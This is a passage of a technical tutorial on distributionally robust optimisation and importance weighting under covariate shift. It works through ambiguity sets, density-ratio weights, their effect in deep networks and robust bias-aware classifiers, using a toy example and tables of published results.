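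Taking the distance between examples into account also separates rules that a divergence ball treats as equal. Suppose x can take any real value, and a rule answers +1 above some threshold between −1 and 0. The training error is 1/6 for any such threshold. With a budget of 0.1, the adversary can raise the error to 0.37 if the threshold is −0.5, and to 0.51 if it is −0.9, because moving the examples at x = −1 by just over 0.1 then gets them misclassified. The cautious learner therefore puts the threshold in the middle, as an SVM does.

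The drawback is that the user must choose a distance, which is hard when the labels can move too. *Distributionally Robust Parametric Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of predicting counts, where a change from 1 to 2 means much more than a change from 1,000 to 1,001.

### Kernel balls as infinitely many moments

Kernel balls lie between moment sets and the balls above. A kernel k(z, z′) is a measure of similarity that equals the product of two feature vectors, Φ(z)·Φ(z′), where Φ may have infinitely many components. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between P and Q is the length of the difference between their average feature vectors, and its square needs only average similarities:

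MMD² = E[k(Z, Z′)] − 2E[k(Z, W)] + E[k(W, W′)],

where Z and Z′ are independent draws from P, and W and W′ from Q.

If Φ consists of a few chosen functions, an MMD ball is a moment set that limits the Euclidean length of the vector of moment errors. With yx as the only feature and a radius of 0.1, the ball contains the distributions with E[yx] between 0.3 and 0.5, the set that guaranteed an error of at most 0.35. With a kernel such as the Gaussian, exp(−‖z − z′‖²/2s²), the ball constrains infinitely many moments, and two distributions have an MMD of zero only if they are identical. A small enough ball therefore contains only distributions that nearly match the data, which a finite list of moments cannot ensure.

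The guarantee works like the one for Scarf's merchant, with a kernel function in place of the quadratic. If f is a weighted combination of the features and c + f(z) is at least ℓ(z) at every z, then every Q in the ball satisfies

E_Q[ℓ] ≤ c + E_P[f] + ε‖f‖,

where ‖f‖ is the length of the vector of weights. The difficulty is to keep c + f above the loss everywhere, which is an infinite list of conditions with no general shortcut.

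### Moving and reweighting at once

The framework of Blanchet and colleagues includes both divergence balls and Wasserstein balls. Each example has a location and a weight, the adversary may change either, and a single cost function covers both changes. A moment constraint keeps the average weight at 1. If the cost of moving an example is infinite, the result is a divergence ball. If the cost of changing a weight is infinite, the result is a Wasserstein ball. The user can also require the weights to average 1 separately for each original example. The adversary may then split an example into heavier and lighter parts and move them, but cannot shift probability from one example to another.

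The two worst-case formulas combine in the same way. Suppose the adversary pays for distance in proportion to the probability moved, and θ for each unit of KL divergence. Let mᵢ be the best net gain from moving example i, that is, the maximum in the Wasserstein formula. The worst-case loss is the smallest value over λ of

λr + λθ log[ (1/n) Σ exp(mᵢ/(λθ)) ].

The adversary moves each example to the most damaging place the constraint allows, then reweights the moved examples exponentially. When θ is very large, this reduces to the Wasserstein formula. The adversary's plan also shows where each example went and how much weight it gained, which can help a user judge whether the worst case is plausible. *Repair-Based Duality for Distributionally Robust Optimization via Conditional-Moment Optimal Transport* (2026) studies the duality theory for transport with conditional moment constraints.

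### Balls and moment sets compared

| | Moment set | KL or chi-squared ball | Wasserstein ball | Kernel ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can contain new data points | Yes, unless the inputs are fixed | No | Yes | Yes |
| Shrinks to the true distribution as data grow | No | Only if the possible outcomes are finite in number | Yes | Yes, for kernels such as the Gaussian |
| Size needed to cover sampling error | About 1/√n per average | About 1/n | About n^(−1/d) in d dimensions | About 1/√n |
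| Further choices for the user | Features | Type of divergence | Distance | Kernel |
| Computing cost | One weight per feature, sometimes a maximum over all inputs | Low, reweighted training | A convex programme for simple losses, otherwise a search around each example | High, usually approximate |

The n^(−1/d) rate in the table means that, in ten dimensions, halving the radius a Wasserstein ball needs to contain the true distribution takes about a thousand times as much data. With 1,000 examples, a Gaussian kernel ball needs a radius of about 0.11 to contain the true distribution with 95% probability, in any number of dimensions.

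But a set of distributions can give a valid guarantee for one decision without containing the true distribution. The chi-squared ball around a sample of continuous data never contains it, yet the ball's penalty is a valid confidence limit. Kuhn and colleagues report that Wasserstein balls can also give a valid guarantee without containing the true distribution, and that a radius of about 1/√n can be enough. If the radius shrinks faster than that, the robust solution behaves like ERM, and if it shrinks more slowly, the shape of the ball matters more than the noise in the data.

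Balls thus work better when data are plentiful and resemble those in use, because they keep all the information in the training distribution. Moment sets cope better with high dimensions, and their margins come directly from the standard errors. *Partition-based Distributionally Robust Optimization via Optimal Transport with Order Cone Constraints*, a 2019 paper, notes that a Wasserstein ball alone can lead to excessively costly decisions and that several groups add moment constraints to shrink it, although constraints on second moments turn the problem into a semidefinite programme.

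### Why divergence balls often return the ordinary classifier

Divergence balls have a weakness in classification. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018) prove in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that, under 0-1 loss, the worst-case error over such a ball ranks classifiers in the same order as their ordinary training error, until the worst-case error reaches 1.

The toy problem shows why. If the adversary can at most double the probability of any example, a rule with error e ≤ 1/2 has worst-case error 2e, because the adversary doubles the probability of every example the rule gets wrong. The KL ball of radius 0.082 gives different worst-case errors but the same ranking of rules.

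| Answers at x = −1, 0, +1 | Training error | Worst case, weights up to double | Worst case, KL ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1, +1, +1 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| +1, +1, +1 | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| −1, −1, +1 | 0.43 | 0.87 | 0.64 |

With 0-1 loss, all mistakes count equally. To reach a given error rate while staying as close as possible to the training distribution, the adversary gives all mistakes one weight and all correct answers another, so the worst-case error depends only on the number of mistakes. A learner who picks a classifier, or tunes a penalty, by worst-case error over such a ball will therefore make the same choice as ERM.

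In practice people train with a smoother loss, which Hu and colleagues also analyse. If the learner knows the training distribution and can use any function, some solution of the robust problem makes the same predictions as the best ordinary classifier. With limited data and a restricted class of functions, robust training is equivalent to ERM with a steeper loss. A KL ball multiplies the slope of the loss at each example by exp(ℓ/γ). When γ = 1, this turns the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin, into the exponential loss e^(−m). The steeper loss is more sensitive to outliers, such as mislabelled examples, but minimizing it still targets the best classifier for the training distribution.

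The argument does not carry over to regression, where the training loss is usually also the loss in use. It also does not imply that the trained classifiers are identical. A steeper loss can move a linear classifier towards neglected examples, which may be how Duchi and Namkoong obtained their gains on rare classes. Hu and colleagues found less benefit. A KL ball with radius 0.5 gave a higher ordinary error than ERM on all eight datasets.

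A larger radius does not help. The main test mix, with 80% of inputs at x = 0, lies at a KL divergence of 0.46 from the training distribution. If the ball is large enough to include this mix, the best rule's error is guaranteed only to be at most 0.59, which is worse than tossing a coin, although its actual error on the mix is 0.12. The guarantee is this weak because the ball also contains distributions in which the labels at each input have changed.

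### Limiting the adversary to groups

Hu and colleagues conclude that the adversary has too much freedom because it can set the weight of every example separately. They propose a form of group distributionally robust optimisation, which divides the training data into groups and lets the adversary change how common each group is, but not the distribution of inputs and labels within it. The user supplies the groups, which might be classes, subtypes of a class, or the times and places of data collection.

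If the groups in the toy problem are the three inputs, the adversary can produce any covariate shift on those inputs and nothing else. The best rule's worst-case error then grows with the radius from 1/6 but never exceeds 0.2. When the adversary is not too powerful and the ball limits the average of (w − 1)², the worst case is

R + √δ · √( Σ p(z)(R_z − R)² ),

where R is the overall error, R_z the error in group z, p(z) the group's share of the data and δ the radius. The second term penalises unequal errors across groups. Under a KL ball, each group's weight is proportional to the exponential of its average loss, so training costs hardly more than ERM.

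An adversary that changes the proportions of groups can change which rule is best. Suppose the groups are the two classes and the adversary can choose any proportions. The rule with the lowest training error, 0.17, has a worst-case error of 0.27, which is its error in class −1. A rule that instead answers −1 about 28% of the time at x = +1 has an error of 0.22 in both classes. It is better against this adversary, although its training error is higher, at 0.22.

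To test the idea, Hu and colleagues merged the classes of four datasets into fewer, broader ones and used the original classes as groups. They trained linear models with a KL radius of 0.5 and averaged the results over 50 random splits. The table gives errors in percent. The worst mix is the most damaging reweighting of the groups in held-out data.

| Dataset | ERM: ordinary | Plain ball: ordinary | Groups: ordinary | ERM: worst mix | Plain ball: worst mix | Groups: worst mix |
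|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20newsgroups | 19.0 | 20.6 | 23.3 | 35.6 | 37.8 | 31.1 |
| satimage | 36.4 | 44.2 | 40.7 | 62.1 | 66.2 | 50.5 |
| letter | 17.5 | 28.0 | 34.2 | 52.1 | 60.1 | 43.0 |
| MNIST | 13.3 | 13.7 | 17.3 | 22.6 | 23.2 | 19.9 |

The plain ball does worse than ERM in every column, while the group method lowers the error on the worst mix by 3 to 12 points. The group method also raises the error on ordinary data, nearly doubling it on the letter dataset. With classes as groups, the trade-off is sometimes much better. On the adult data, the error on the worst class mix falls from 30.4% to 19.1%, while the ordinary error rises from 15.3% to 18.7%.

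These tests favour the group method because the simulated shift used the same groups and radius as training. The guarantee does not cover shifts that change the data within a group, such as the appearance of a new kind of example.

Nguyen and colleagues require the label distribution at each input to belong to an exponential family, the form that maximum entropy produces. They set one KL radius for the input frequencies and a separate one for each input's label distribution. They show that a single overall radius would produce a much larger set, which contains the distributions allowed by every way of dividing that radius between inputs and labels.

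### Better-shaped sets

Several proposals from 2026 change the shape of the ball instead of its radius. A Wasserstein adversary can use its whole transport budget in one place, so *Local-Discrepancy Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Papagoudis and Boskos, 2026) divides the space into regions and gives each its own budget. The dual keeps its form, with one multiplier per region instead of a single λ.

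Papagoudis and Boskos tested this on the placement of two fire stations, each serving part of a long, narrow city, using 100 simulated incidents per trial. The ordinary ball had a radius of 0.319, and the three regions had budgets of 0.100, 0.195 and 0.109. The local budgets add up to more than 0.319, but the adversary can no longer concentrate them in one region. The local sets led to a lower true cost than the ball in 93 of 100 trials for one station and 68 for the other. Papagoudis and Boskos chose the radii by simulating from a known family that included the true distribution, which few users could do. They do not yet have a finite-sample guarantee.

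Chen and colleagues address contamination, where a share ε of the data in use may come from anywhere. The worst case is then

(1 − ε) · (average loss) + ε · (largest possible loss),

which is infinite for a loss without an upper limit, such as squared error on unbounded data. They learn a region that holds most of the probability, confine the contamination to it, and bound the contribution of the remaining tail separately with a moment condition. Part of the sample serves to certify how much probability the region holds. With 1,000 examples for this purpose and 95% confidence, the uncertified tail cannot be smaller than about 4%. In tests on stock ordering with heavy-tailed demand, house prices in new areas and comments about different demographic groups, the method predicted better than standard robust baselines and took less time to solve.

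Wen and Yang (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling*, use a generative model as the adversary. Their set contains the distributions that a diffusion model or a similar network can produce while its training loss on the original data stays below a limit. That limit bounds the reversed KL divergence, KL(P, Q), which stays finite when Q includes new points but not when Q leaves out data that occurred. The adversary can therefore add realistic new examples but cannot leave out the original ones. Their method did better than other robust methods based on generative models at predicting time series and classifying images under shift. However, the set does not include shifts that the generative model cannot produce.

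## Reweighting training examples to resemble the test inputs

A learner who prepares for the worst case prepares for many distributions that will never occur, which is why the KL ball that contained the toy problem's main test mix gave such a weak guarantee. Often the learner can narrow the possibilities by using unlabelled test inputs. A hospital has scans of its own patients before anyone has diagnosed them, and a lender has the application forms of everyone it turned down. These show which inputs will be common in use, so the learner can train for that mix alone. In the toy problem, the learner would see that 80% of the test inputs are at x = 0 and give the training examples there more weight.

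### The identity behind the weights

Give each training example the importance weight

w(x) = p_test(x) / p_train(x).

Then, for any function f of the input and label,

E_test[f(x, y)] = Σ p_test(x) p(y|x) f(x, y)
= Σ p_train(x) w(x) p(y|x) f(x, y)
= E_train[w(x) f(x, y)].

The first line assumes covariate shift, since it uses the same p(y|x) for test and training data. The second line replaces p_test(x) with p_train(x)w(x), which works only if every input that can occur at test time can also occur in training.

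The weighted average loss on the training sample estimates the expected loss on test data, so the learner can minimise it in place of the ordinary average. In *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, Shimodaira (2000) studied this approach for models fitted by maximum likelihood.

The weights in the toy problem are 0.3, 2.4 and 0.3. The weighted error of the best rule is (0.3 × 0.2 + 2.4 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.2)/3 = 0.12, which equals its risk on the test mix. The weighted average of yx is also 0.12, its value under the test mix, so weighting recovers the moment that the minimax classifiers lacked. A learner who knows the test inputs and this moment can guarantee an error of at most 0.44. Adding the weighted average label, 0.64, lowers this bound to 0.16, because with so many +1 labels the adversary can no longer split the labels at x = 0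 evenly.

Both assumptions can fail. Label shift can produce the same unlabelled inputs as covariate shift, as in the earlier example, and weighted training would then keep the worse rule. Weights that depend on the label suit that case better. The other assumption fails when, for example, a lender has refused everyone below some income. The lender knows who defaulted only among the customers it accepted, so it has no examples from the refused group to weight. The weighted average then omits these applicants, however many mistakes the rule makes on them.

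### Estimating the weights

The learner usually has two samples of inputs and no formula for either density. The obvious approach is to estimate both densities and divide, but density estimation is hard in many dimensions, and a small error in a small denominator produces a large error in the ratio. Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues (2007), in *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, therefore estimate the ratio directly. Their method looks for the w that minimises the KL divergence from the test density to the reweighted training density. Since

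KL(p_test, w·p_train) = constant − E_test[log w(x)],

this means making the average of log w over the test inputs as large as possible while keeping the average of w over the training inputs at 1.

Another method trains a classifier to tell test inputs from training inputs. If the two samples have the same size, the odds that an input at x came from the test sample equal w(x). At x = 0 in the toy problem, a perfect classifier gives a probability of 0.706 that the input came from the test sample, so w(0) is 0.706/0.294, or 2.4.

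Kernel mean matching uses moments. It chooses weights between 0 and some cap, with an average close to 1, that minimise the length of

(1/n) Σ wᵢ Φ(xᵢ) − (1/t) Σ Φ(x̃ⱼ),

where the xᵢ are the n training inputs and the x̃ⱼ are the t test inputs. This length is the maximum mean discrepancy between the reweighted training inputs and the test inputs. As with the kernel balls, the learner needs only similarities between pairs of points, and finding the weights is a convex quadratic problem.

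The features in Φ determine what the weights can correct. The mean of x is 0 in both training and test, so if the toy learner matches only that mean, leaving every weight at 1 satisfies the constraint exactly. If it also matches the mean of x², which is 0.2 in the test mix, the weights are exactly 0.3, 2.4 and 0.3.

When several sets of capped weights match the chosen test moments, Wen and colleagues let an adversary pick the set that gives the highest weighted loss, and the learner minimises that loss. The ambiguity set therefore contains only input distributions consistent with the observed data. Wen and colleagues suggest penalising mismatches instead of forbidding them, because moments estimated from a small test sample are also inaccurate.

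### The cost in variance

Suppose the learner knows the weights exactly. A weighted average is still noisier than an ordinary one, because a few heavily weighted examples contribute most of it. The usual measure is the effective sample size,

n / E_train[w²].

In the toy problem E_train[w²] is (0.09 + 5.76 + 0.09)/3 = 1.98, so 1,000 weighted training examples give about as precise an estimate as 1,000/1.98 ≈ 505 labelled test examples. This is a rule of thumb, and the exact figure depends on the quantity being estimated. For the error of the best rule, it is about 557.

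Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, show that the same second moment appears in the error bounds. If the weights never exceed M, then for a rule fixed in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ,

risk in use ≤ weighted training error + 2M log(1/δ)/(3n) + √(2 E_train[w²] log(1/δ)/n).

For the toy problem with 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, the two added terms total 0.114, compared with 0.079 without a shift. Cortes and colleagues also prove a lower bound that grows with E_train[w²] − 1, so a better proof cannot remove this dependence.

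Weights often have no upper limit. *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"* (Shalizi, 2012) calls the assumption that they do "so incredibly restrictive as to be useless", using the example of two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 whose means differ by 0.05. The distributions are nearly identical, yet their ratio grows without limit far out in the tail. The second moment of the weights is still only 1.0025. For means that differ by μ it is exp(μ²), which is about 2.7 when μ = 1 and 8,100 when μ = 3. Cortes and colleagues prove a bound that needs only a finite second moment, although it shrinks like n^(−3/8) instead of n^(−1/2).

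The second moment of the weights can also be infinite. If the training and test inputs are normally distributed, this happens when the training standard deviation is less than about 0.71 times the test standard deviation. In a two-dimensional experiment by Cortes and colleagues, weighted training still had an error close to 50% after 5,000 examples when this ratio was 0.3, but it learned quickly when the ratio was 0.75. Inputs far from the centre are rare in the narrower training sample, and the few that appear get enormous weights.

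This gets worse in high dimensions, because the second moments of the per-feature weights multiply when the features are independent. With ten independent features that each shift as the toy input does, E_train[w²] is 1.98¹⁰, or about 926, so 1,000 training examples have an effective sample size of about one.

### Weaker weights

A common remedy is to accept some bias in return for less variance. Segovia-Martín, Mazuelas and Liu (2023), in *Double-Weighting for Covariate Shift Adaptation*, describe two versions. Shimodaira's flattened weights raise the ratio to a power γ between 0 and 1. Relative weights, from later work by Yamada and others, are

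p_test(x) / (γ p_test(x) + (1 − γ) p_train(x)),

which never exceeds 1/γ. The table shows both for the toy problem with γ = 1/2, rescaled to average 1.

| Weights | At x = −1, 0, +1 | Effective size of 1,000 examples | Estimate of E[yx] in use (true value 0.12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 1, 1 | 1,000 | 0.40 |
| Flattened | 0.62, 1.76, 0.62 | 777 | 0.25 |
| Relative | 0.59, 1.81, 0.59 | 751 | 0.24 |
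| Full | 0.3, 2.4, 0.3 | 505 | 0.12 |

With 1,000 examples the full weights are best here, because the standard error of their estimate of E[yx] is only 0.007. The weaker weights do better when the sample is small or the ratio is extreme. Segovia-Martín and colleagues also weight the test inputs, which lets them cap the training weights without this bias.

One can also reduce the variance without weakening the weights. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Minimax Optimal Two-Stage Algorithm for Moment Estimation under Covariate Shift*, fit a model f̂ on half the training data, average its predictions over the test inputs, and use the weights only to correct its mistakes on the other half:

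average of f̂(x) over test inputs + weighted average of (y − f̂(x)) over training examples.

If f̂ is good, the residuals are small, so multiplying them by large weights does less harm. For the average label in the toy problem, with an exact f̂, known weights and 1,000 examples for the correction, the standard error falls from 0.040 to 0.027. When the learner must also estimate the weights, Zhang and colleagues cap them and prove that the result converges to the right value if either the model or the weights converge to their right values.

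### When weights help

Weights change which rule is best only if no available rule is best at every input. The toy rule −1, +1, +1 is best at every input, so a learner who can choose any rule does not need weights.

The same holds for log loss when the model is correctly specified, meaning that some setting of its parameters gives the true p(y|x). *Lecture 3* (Tian, 2024) shows that, at any input x, the expected log loss of any other setting exceeds that of the true one by the KL divergence between the true label probabilities and those it predicts. This divergence is never negative, so the true setting minimises the risk for every distribution of inputs.

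In that case, weighting only adds variance. Suppose the average of y is the same at every input and the learner wants to estimate it. The plain average of n labels has variance σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of one label. With the toy weights the variance is 1.98σ²/n, about the same as a plain average of half as many labels.

When the model is misspecified, weights can matter a great deal. Suppose the toy learner must give the same answer at every input, and the test inputs −1, 0 and +1 have probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. In training, 63% of labels are +1, so the unweighted learner answers +1. Only 33% of the test labels are +1, so its test error is 0.67. The weights 2.4, 0.3 and 0.3 change its answer to −1 and cut the test error to 0.33. A learner that can choose any rule gets 0.19 without weights, so improving the model is better than reweighting a bad one where the data allow it.

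Wen and colleagues describe three cases of fitting a straight line to data. If the true relation is cubic and the test inputs lie in a short stretch of the curve, weighting helps, because a line can fit that stretch well but not the whole curve. If the line is always within a small amount ε of the true relation, it fits well under any test distribution, so weighting helps little. If the line is right everywhere except at one point, weighting matters only if the test inputs concentrate on that point.

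Wen and colleagues propose a test for whether weights can help. They train one model with ordinary ERM and another against an adversary who may choose any weights in the range the user considers possible, then compare the two models' worst-case losses. If the losses differ, no available rule is best against every weighting, and weights can help for some shifts in that range. If the losses are equal, weights are almost certainly unnecessary. The exceptions are contrived, and none occurred in their experiments. The idea goes back to White, who in 1981 compared weighted and unweighted regressions to detect misspecified models.

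According to Wen and colleagues, Shimodaira proved that for a misspecified model, the full ratio is the best weighting as the sample grows. With a finite sample, the learner has to compare the bias the weights remove with the variance they add.

### Why weights fade in flexible networks

These arguments suggest that large neural networks, which can represent almost any rule, need weights less than simple models do. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that the weights may have no lasting effect in such networks. They trained an image network to tell cats from dogs, with 5,000 photographs of each, and weighted one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network called dogs, but after 1,000 passes through the data the effect was gone. On an average test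 image, 82% of the 17 differently weighted networks gave the same answer, compared with 78% of networks trained with the same class weights but different random starting points.

They found the same pattern when they trained BERT, a language model, to recognise paraphrases. People usually train BERT on a new task for three or four passes over the data, but under extreme weights the share of sentence pairs it classified as paraphrases took over 100 passes to settle. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reports the same result for cats and dogs after 500 passes.

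Weighting the log loss has less and less effect as a network trains past the point where it classifies every training example correctly. For an example with a large margin m, the loss is close to e^(−m). Multiplying it by a weight w gives e^(−(m − log w)), which is the same as reducing the margin by log w. Even a weight of 256 reduces it by only about 5.5. Once the network classifies every training example correctly, it can keep lowering its loss by scaling up its outputs, so the margins grow and this fixed reduction matters less. For linear models, training approaches the separating boundary with the widest margin, which depends on the examples' positions and not their weights. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) analyze the effect formally in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*.

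*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) extends the result to weights that change during training. Its theorems cover importance weighting and most training over divergence balls and groups, as long as the weight of every example settles at a positive value. With squared loss and a linear model that has more parameters than examples, every training step adds a combination of the training inputs to the parameters. If those inputs are linearly independent, only one solution reachable by such steps fits all the labels, so the weights change the path to that solution but not the solution. Zhai and colleagues prove that very wide networks behave in nearly the same way.

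The effect of the weights fades only if the model can fit every training label. The toy learner cannot, because the same x occurs with both labels and no rule has a training error below 1/6, so the weights keep their effect however long training lasts. By contrast, a model can fit every label in data such as photographs, where inputs hardly ever repeat. The effect of the weights faded even when Byrd and Lipton gave 5% of the images the wrong label.

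This can do harm because a network that fits its training data is often not close to the best rule on every input. The gap is especially likely on kinds of example that are rare in training, which are the ones weighting is supposed to help with.

### How to keep the effect

The simplest way to make the weights matter is to stop training early. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a small network on four kinds of handwritten digit, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Without weights, the network could tell the common digits apart by step 40 but the rare ones only at step 183. With weights, it improved on all four together and separated them by about step 70. In a simplified model, they prove that ordinary training learns the differences among common classes about √R times as fast as those among rare classes, where R is the ratio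 of class sizes. Weights proportional to one over the square root of class frequency make the speeds nearly equal, though weighted and unweighted training end at the same solution. Zhai and colleagues object that early stopping has worked on some easy tasks but has not brought significant gains over ERM in real applications.

Penalising large parameters also preserves some of the effect of reweighting. Byrd and Lipton found this with an L2 penalty, which limits the growth of the margins, but not with dropout, which switches off random units during training and does not limit the margins. They object that the strength of the correction then depends on a penalty that was not chosen for that purpose. Zhai and colleagues prove that the penalty works only if it noticeably worsens the fit to the training data. If a wide network trained with the penalty and squared loss still gets its training loss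 below ε, its predictions differ from those of ordinary training by at most about √ε.

Weights can keep their effect if the loss is changed. Zhai and colleagues point to losses that fall like m^(−α) for a large margin m, instead of exponentially. Since w·m^(−α) equals (m/w^(1/α))^(−α), a weight w multiplies the margin an example needs by w^(1/α) instead of adding a constant to it, and this effect does not fade as margins grow. Adjusting the network's scores by class can have a similar effect, but only if the adjustment multiplies the scores, because adding a constant changes the path of training without changing where it ends.

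One can also retrain only the last layer of a network on fresh data, so that there are fewer parameters than examples and the model can no longer fit everything. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, show that weights then work but must be larger than the usual ratio of class sizes. If the rare class has share π and there are d parameters for n examples, the weight that equalises the two error rates under squared loss is

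r + (r − 1) · (d/n) / (2π − d/n), where r = (1 − π)/π.

With π = 0.2 and d/n = 0.2, the weight that equalises the errors is 7 instead of 4. If d/n reaches 0.4, no weight equalises them. In tests on photographs of faces, Stromberg and colleagues likewise found that smaller retraining samples needed larger weights. Byrd and Lipton had suggested discarding examples from the common class instead, since this did affect their networks. In the setting of Stromberg and colleagues, discarding gives a higher error than the best weight. For classes that are bell curves with centres four standard deviations apart, their formulas give an error of 9.1% after discarding and 5.5% with the best weight.

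### Weighting in a learned representation

Many shifts have nothing to do with the label. Suppose each toy example also records which of two machines measured it, and the machines' shares go from 50% each in training to 95% and 5% in use. The machine does not affect the label, but including it in the weights multiplies E_train[w²] by 1.81 and cuts the effective size of 1,000 examples from 505 to 279. Leaving the machine out of the weights restores the effective size to 505.

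Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, train a network to compress the input into a few features that keep the information about the label, estimate the density ratio of those features, and fit a weighted predictor to them. Their error bounds depend on the number of compressed features instead of the number of original ones. For example, with 100 inputs, five compressed features and moderately smooth functions, halving the bound takes about 23 times as much data instead of 2⁵² times. Their method had the highest average accuracy of four variants across six datasets. The bounds assume that the compressed features lose nothing relevant to the label. If they do, p(y | features) can differ between training and test even when p(y|x) does not, in which case the weights no longer correct the shift.

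The representation can also change during training. *Accelerated Dynamic Importance Weighting with Versatile Divergence-Minimizing Estimators* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) re-estimates the weights for every small batch from the network's current features or losses. Each time, it takes a single small step from the previous weights instead of solving a full kernel mean matching problem, as earlier work did. This is much faster and gives comparable or better accuracy. The method also allows for changes in p(y|x), but this requires a small labelled sample from the test distribution.

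### What nonnegative weights cannot do

With labelled data from both distributions, one can train on a weighted mixture of the two even if p(y|x) differs between them. However, Chen and Feng (2026) show in *Reweighting for Transfer Classification* that the mixture can favour the wrong label at some inputs. Each distribution contributes its density at an input times the difference between its probabilities of +1 and −1 there, and the sign of the weighted sum is the label the mixture favours. If this contribution is 0.2 for the test distribution and −0.3 for the training distribution, the mixture favours the wrong label once the training data get more than 40% of the weight. Using the same weight at every input can therefore help at some inputs and harm at others.

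More training data cannot remove this uncertainty. In one class of problems, Chen and Feng prove that m training examples are worth at most about

s² / (1/m + τ²)

test examples, where s measures how strongly the training labels carry over and τ how far the two decision boundaries may differ. With s = 1 and τ = 0.1, even unlimited training data are worth only about 100 labelled test examples.

Their strongest result concerns training labels that are systematically reversed, so that a learner could get an accurate rule by flipping them. Weighting alone cannot flip labels, so if every label in both samples happens to be the wrong one for the test distribution, a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel returns that wrong label whatever nonnegative weights it uses. Such samples are rare, but when the test sample is at most half the size of the training sample, they are common enough to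 make the worst-case risk of weighting exponentially larger than that of the best method. This holds even if the learner knows the labels are reversed and chooses the weights after seeing all the data.

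## When training and test inputs barely overlap

Importance weighting needs training examples that resemble the test inputs, and sometimes there are few or none. The learner then has to rely on any relevant examples it has or give uncertain predictions for those test inputs.

In *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, Fang, Lu and colleagues distinguish four cases according to the support of each distribution, the region where inputs can occur. The training and test supports may match, the training support may be wider, the test support may be wider, or the two may overlap only in part. Existing methods work well in the first two cases, but Fang, Lu and colleagues think the last two are more common nowadays and under-explored.

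### Keeping the training averages

In 2014 Liu and Ziebart, in *Robust Classification Under Sample Selection Bias*, proposed a classifier that admits ignorance. Their robust bias-aware classifier uses log loss on the test inputs and lets an adversary choose the label probabilities p(y|x). The adversary must reproduce the training moments c on the training inputs:

Σ p_train(x) p(y|x) f(x, y) = c,

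where f is the feature mapping. These moments need no reweighting, so no heavily weighted example can make them noisy. The adversary does need some constraint. With full freedom it would always produce the opposite of the learner's classifier, as *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) points out.

The minimax theorem turns the game into a maximum-entropy problem. The learner maximises the conditional entropy of the label, averaged over the test inputs, subject to the training moments. With a multiplier vector θ for the moments and a multiplier κ(x) that makes the probabilities at x sum to 1, setting the derivative with respect to p(y|x) to zero gives

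−p_test(x) (log p(y|x) + 1) + p_train(x) θ·f(x, y) + κ(x) = 0,

and therefore

p(y|x) ∝ exp( (p_train(x) / p_test(x)) · θ·f(x, y) ).

The robust classifier with moment constraints is logistic regression with its scores multiplied by the ratio of training to test input density, which is the inverse of the importance weight. Where there are no training data, the ratio is zero and the classifier gives every label the same probability. Where training inputs are much more common than test inputs, its predictions become very confident.

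The best θ minimises the expected log loss on test data. The gradient of this loss can be estimated from ordinary training data, without test labels. Differentiating the loss produces a factor p_train(x)/p_test(x), which cancels the p_test(x) in the average. This leaves the difference between the classifier's moments and the observed ones, both on training inputs.

In the toy problem, suppose the learner keeps two training averages, E[y] = 0.267 and E[yx] = 0.4. The table compares three classifiers on the main test mix, using exact moments and weights.

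| Classifier | Probability of +1 at x = −1, 0, +1 | Expected log loss on the test mix | Worst case over labels that fit the training averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.31, 0.68, 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| Importance-weighted logistic regression | 0.38, 0.85, 0.98 | 0.41 | 0.90 |
| Robust bias-aware | 0.38, 0.55, 0.98 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

The robust classifier has the same loss for every labelling that fits the training averages, so its guarantee is exact. To meet the constraints, it makes confident predictions at x = +1, where few test inputs fall, and predicts close to 50-50 at x = 0, where most of them do. The true probabilities are 0.2, 0.9 and 0.8, so predicting close to 50-50 at x = 0 increases its test loss.

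Whether the caution is worthwhile depends on how many training examples there are at x = 0. With 1,000 training examples in total, about 333 are at x = 0, enough to estimate the chance of a +1 label there to within about 0.02, so ignoring them wastes useful data. With only three examples at x = 0, all three would be +1 about 73% of the time, and a learner that trusted them would then be far too confident.

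The difference is greatest at inputs absent from training. If x = 2 appeared at test time, the logistic regression in the table would give +1 a probability of 0.98, because it extends its trend along x. The robust classifier would give it 0.5.

### Evidence for the robust classifier

Liu and Ziebart tested their method on four two-class UCI datasets, each with 50 biased training samples and unbiased test samples. They measured log loss in bits, so a classifier that always predicts 50-50 scores 1. The robust classifier did better than this on all four datasets. Logistic regression, with and without importance weights, did significantly worse than 50-50 on three, even with heavy penalties on large parameters. On the fourth, a dataset of nursery school applications, logistic regression beat the robust method because its assumptions held well enough in both samples.

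Much of the advantage comes from avoiding confident mistakes. *Kernel Robust Bias-Aware Prediction under Covariate Shift* (Liu, Fathony and Ziebart, 2017) uses a kernel to add moment constraints, which leaves the adversary fewer labellings to choose from. The table shows some of its results, with log loss in bits.

| Dataset | Log loss of a uniform guess | Robust: log loss | Weighted: log loss | Robust: accuracy | Weighted: accuracy | Unweighted: accuracy |
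|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 2.00 | 1.92 | 87.69 | 38% | 33% | 37% |
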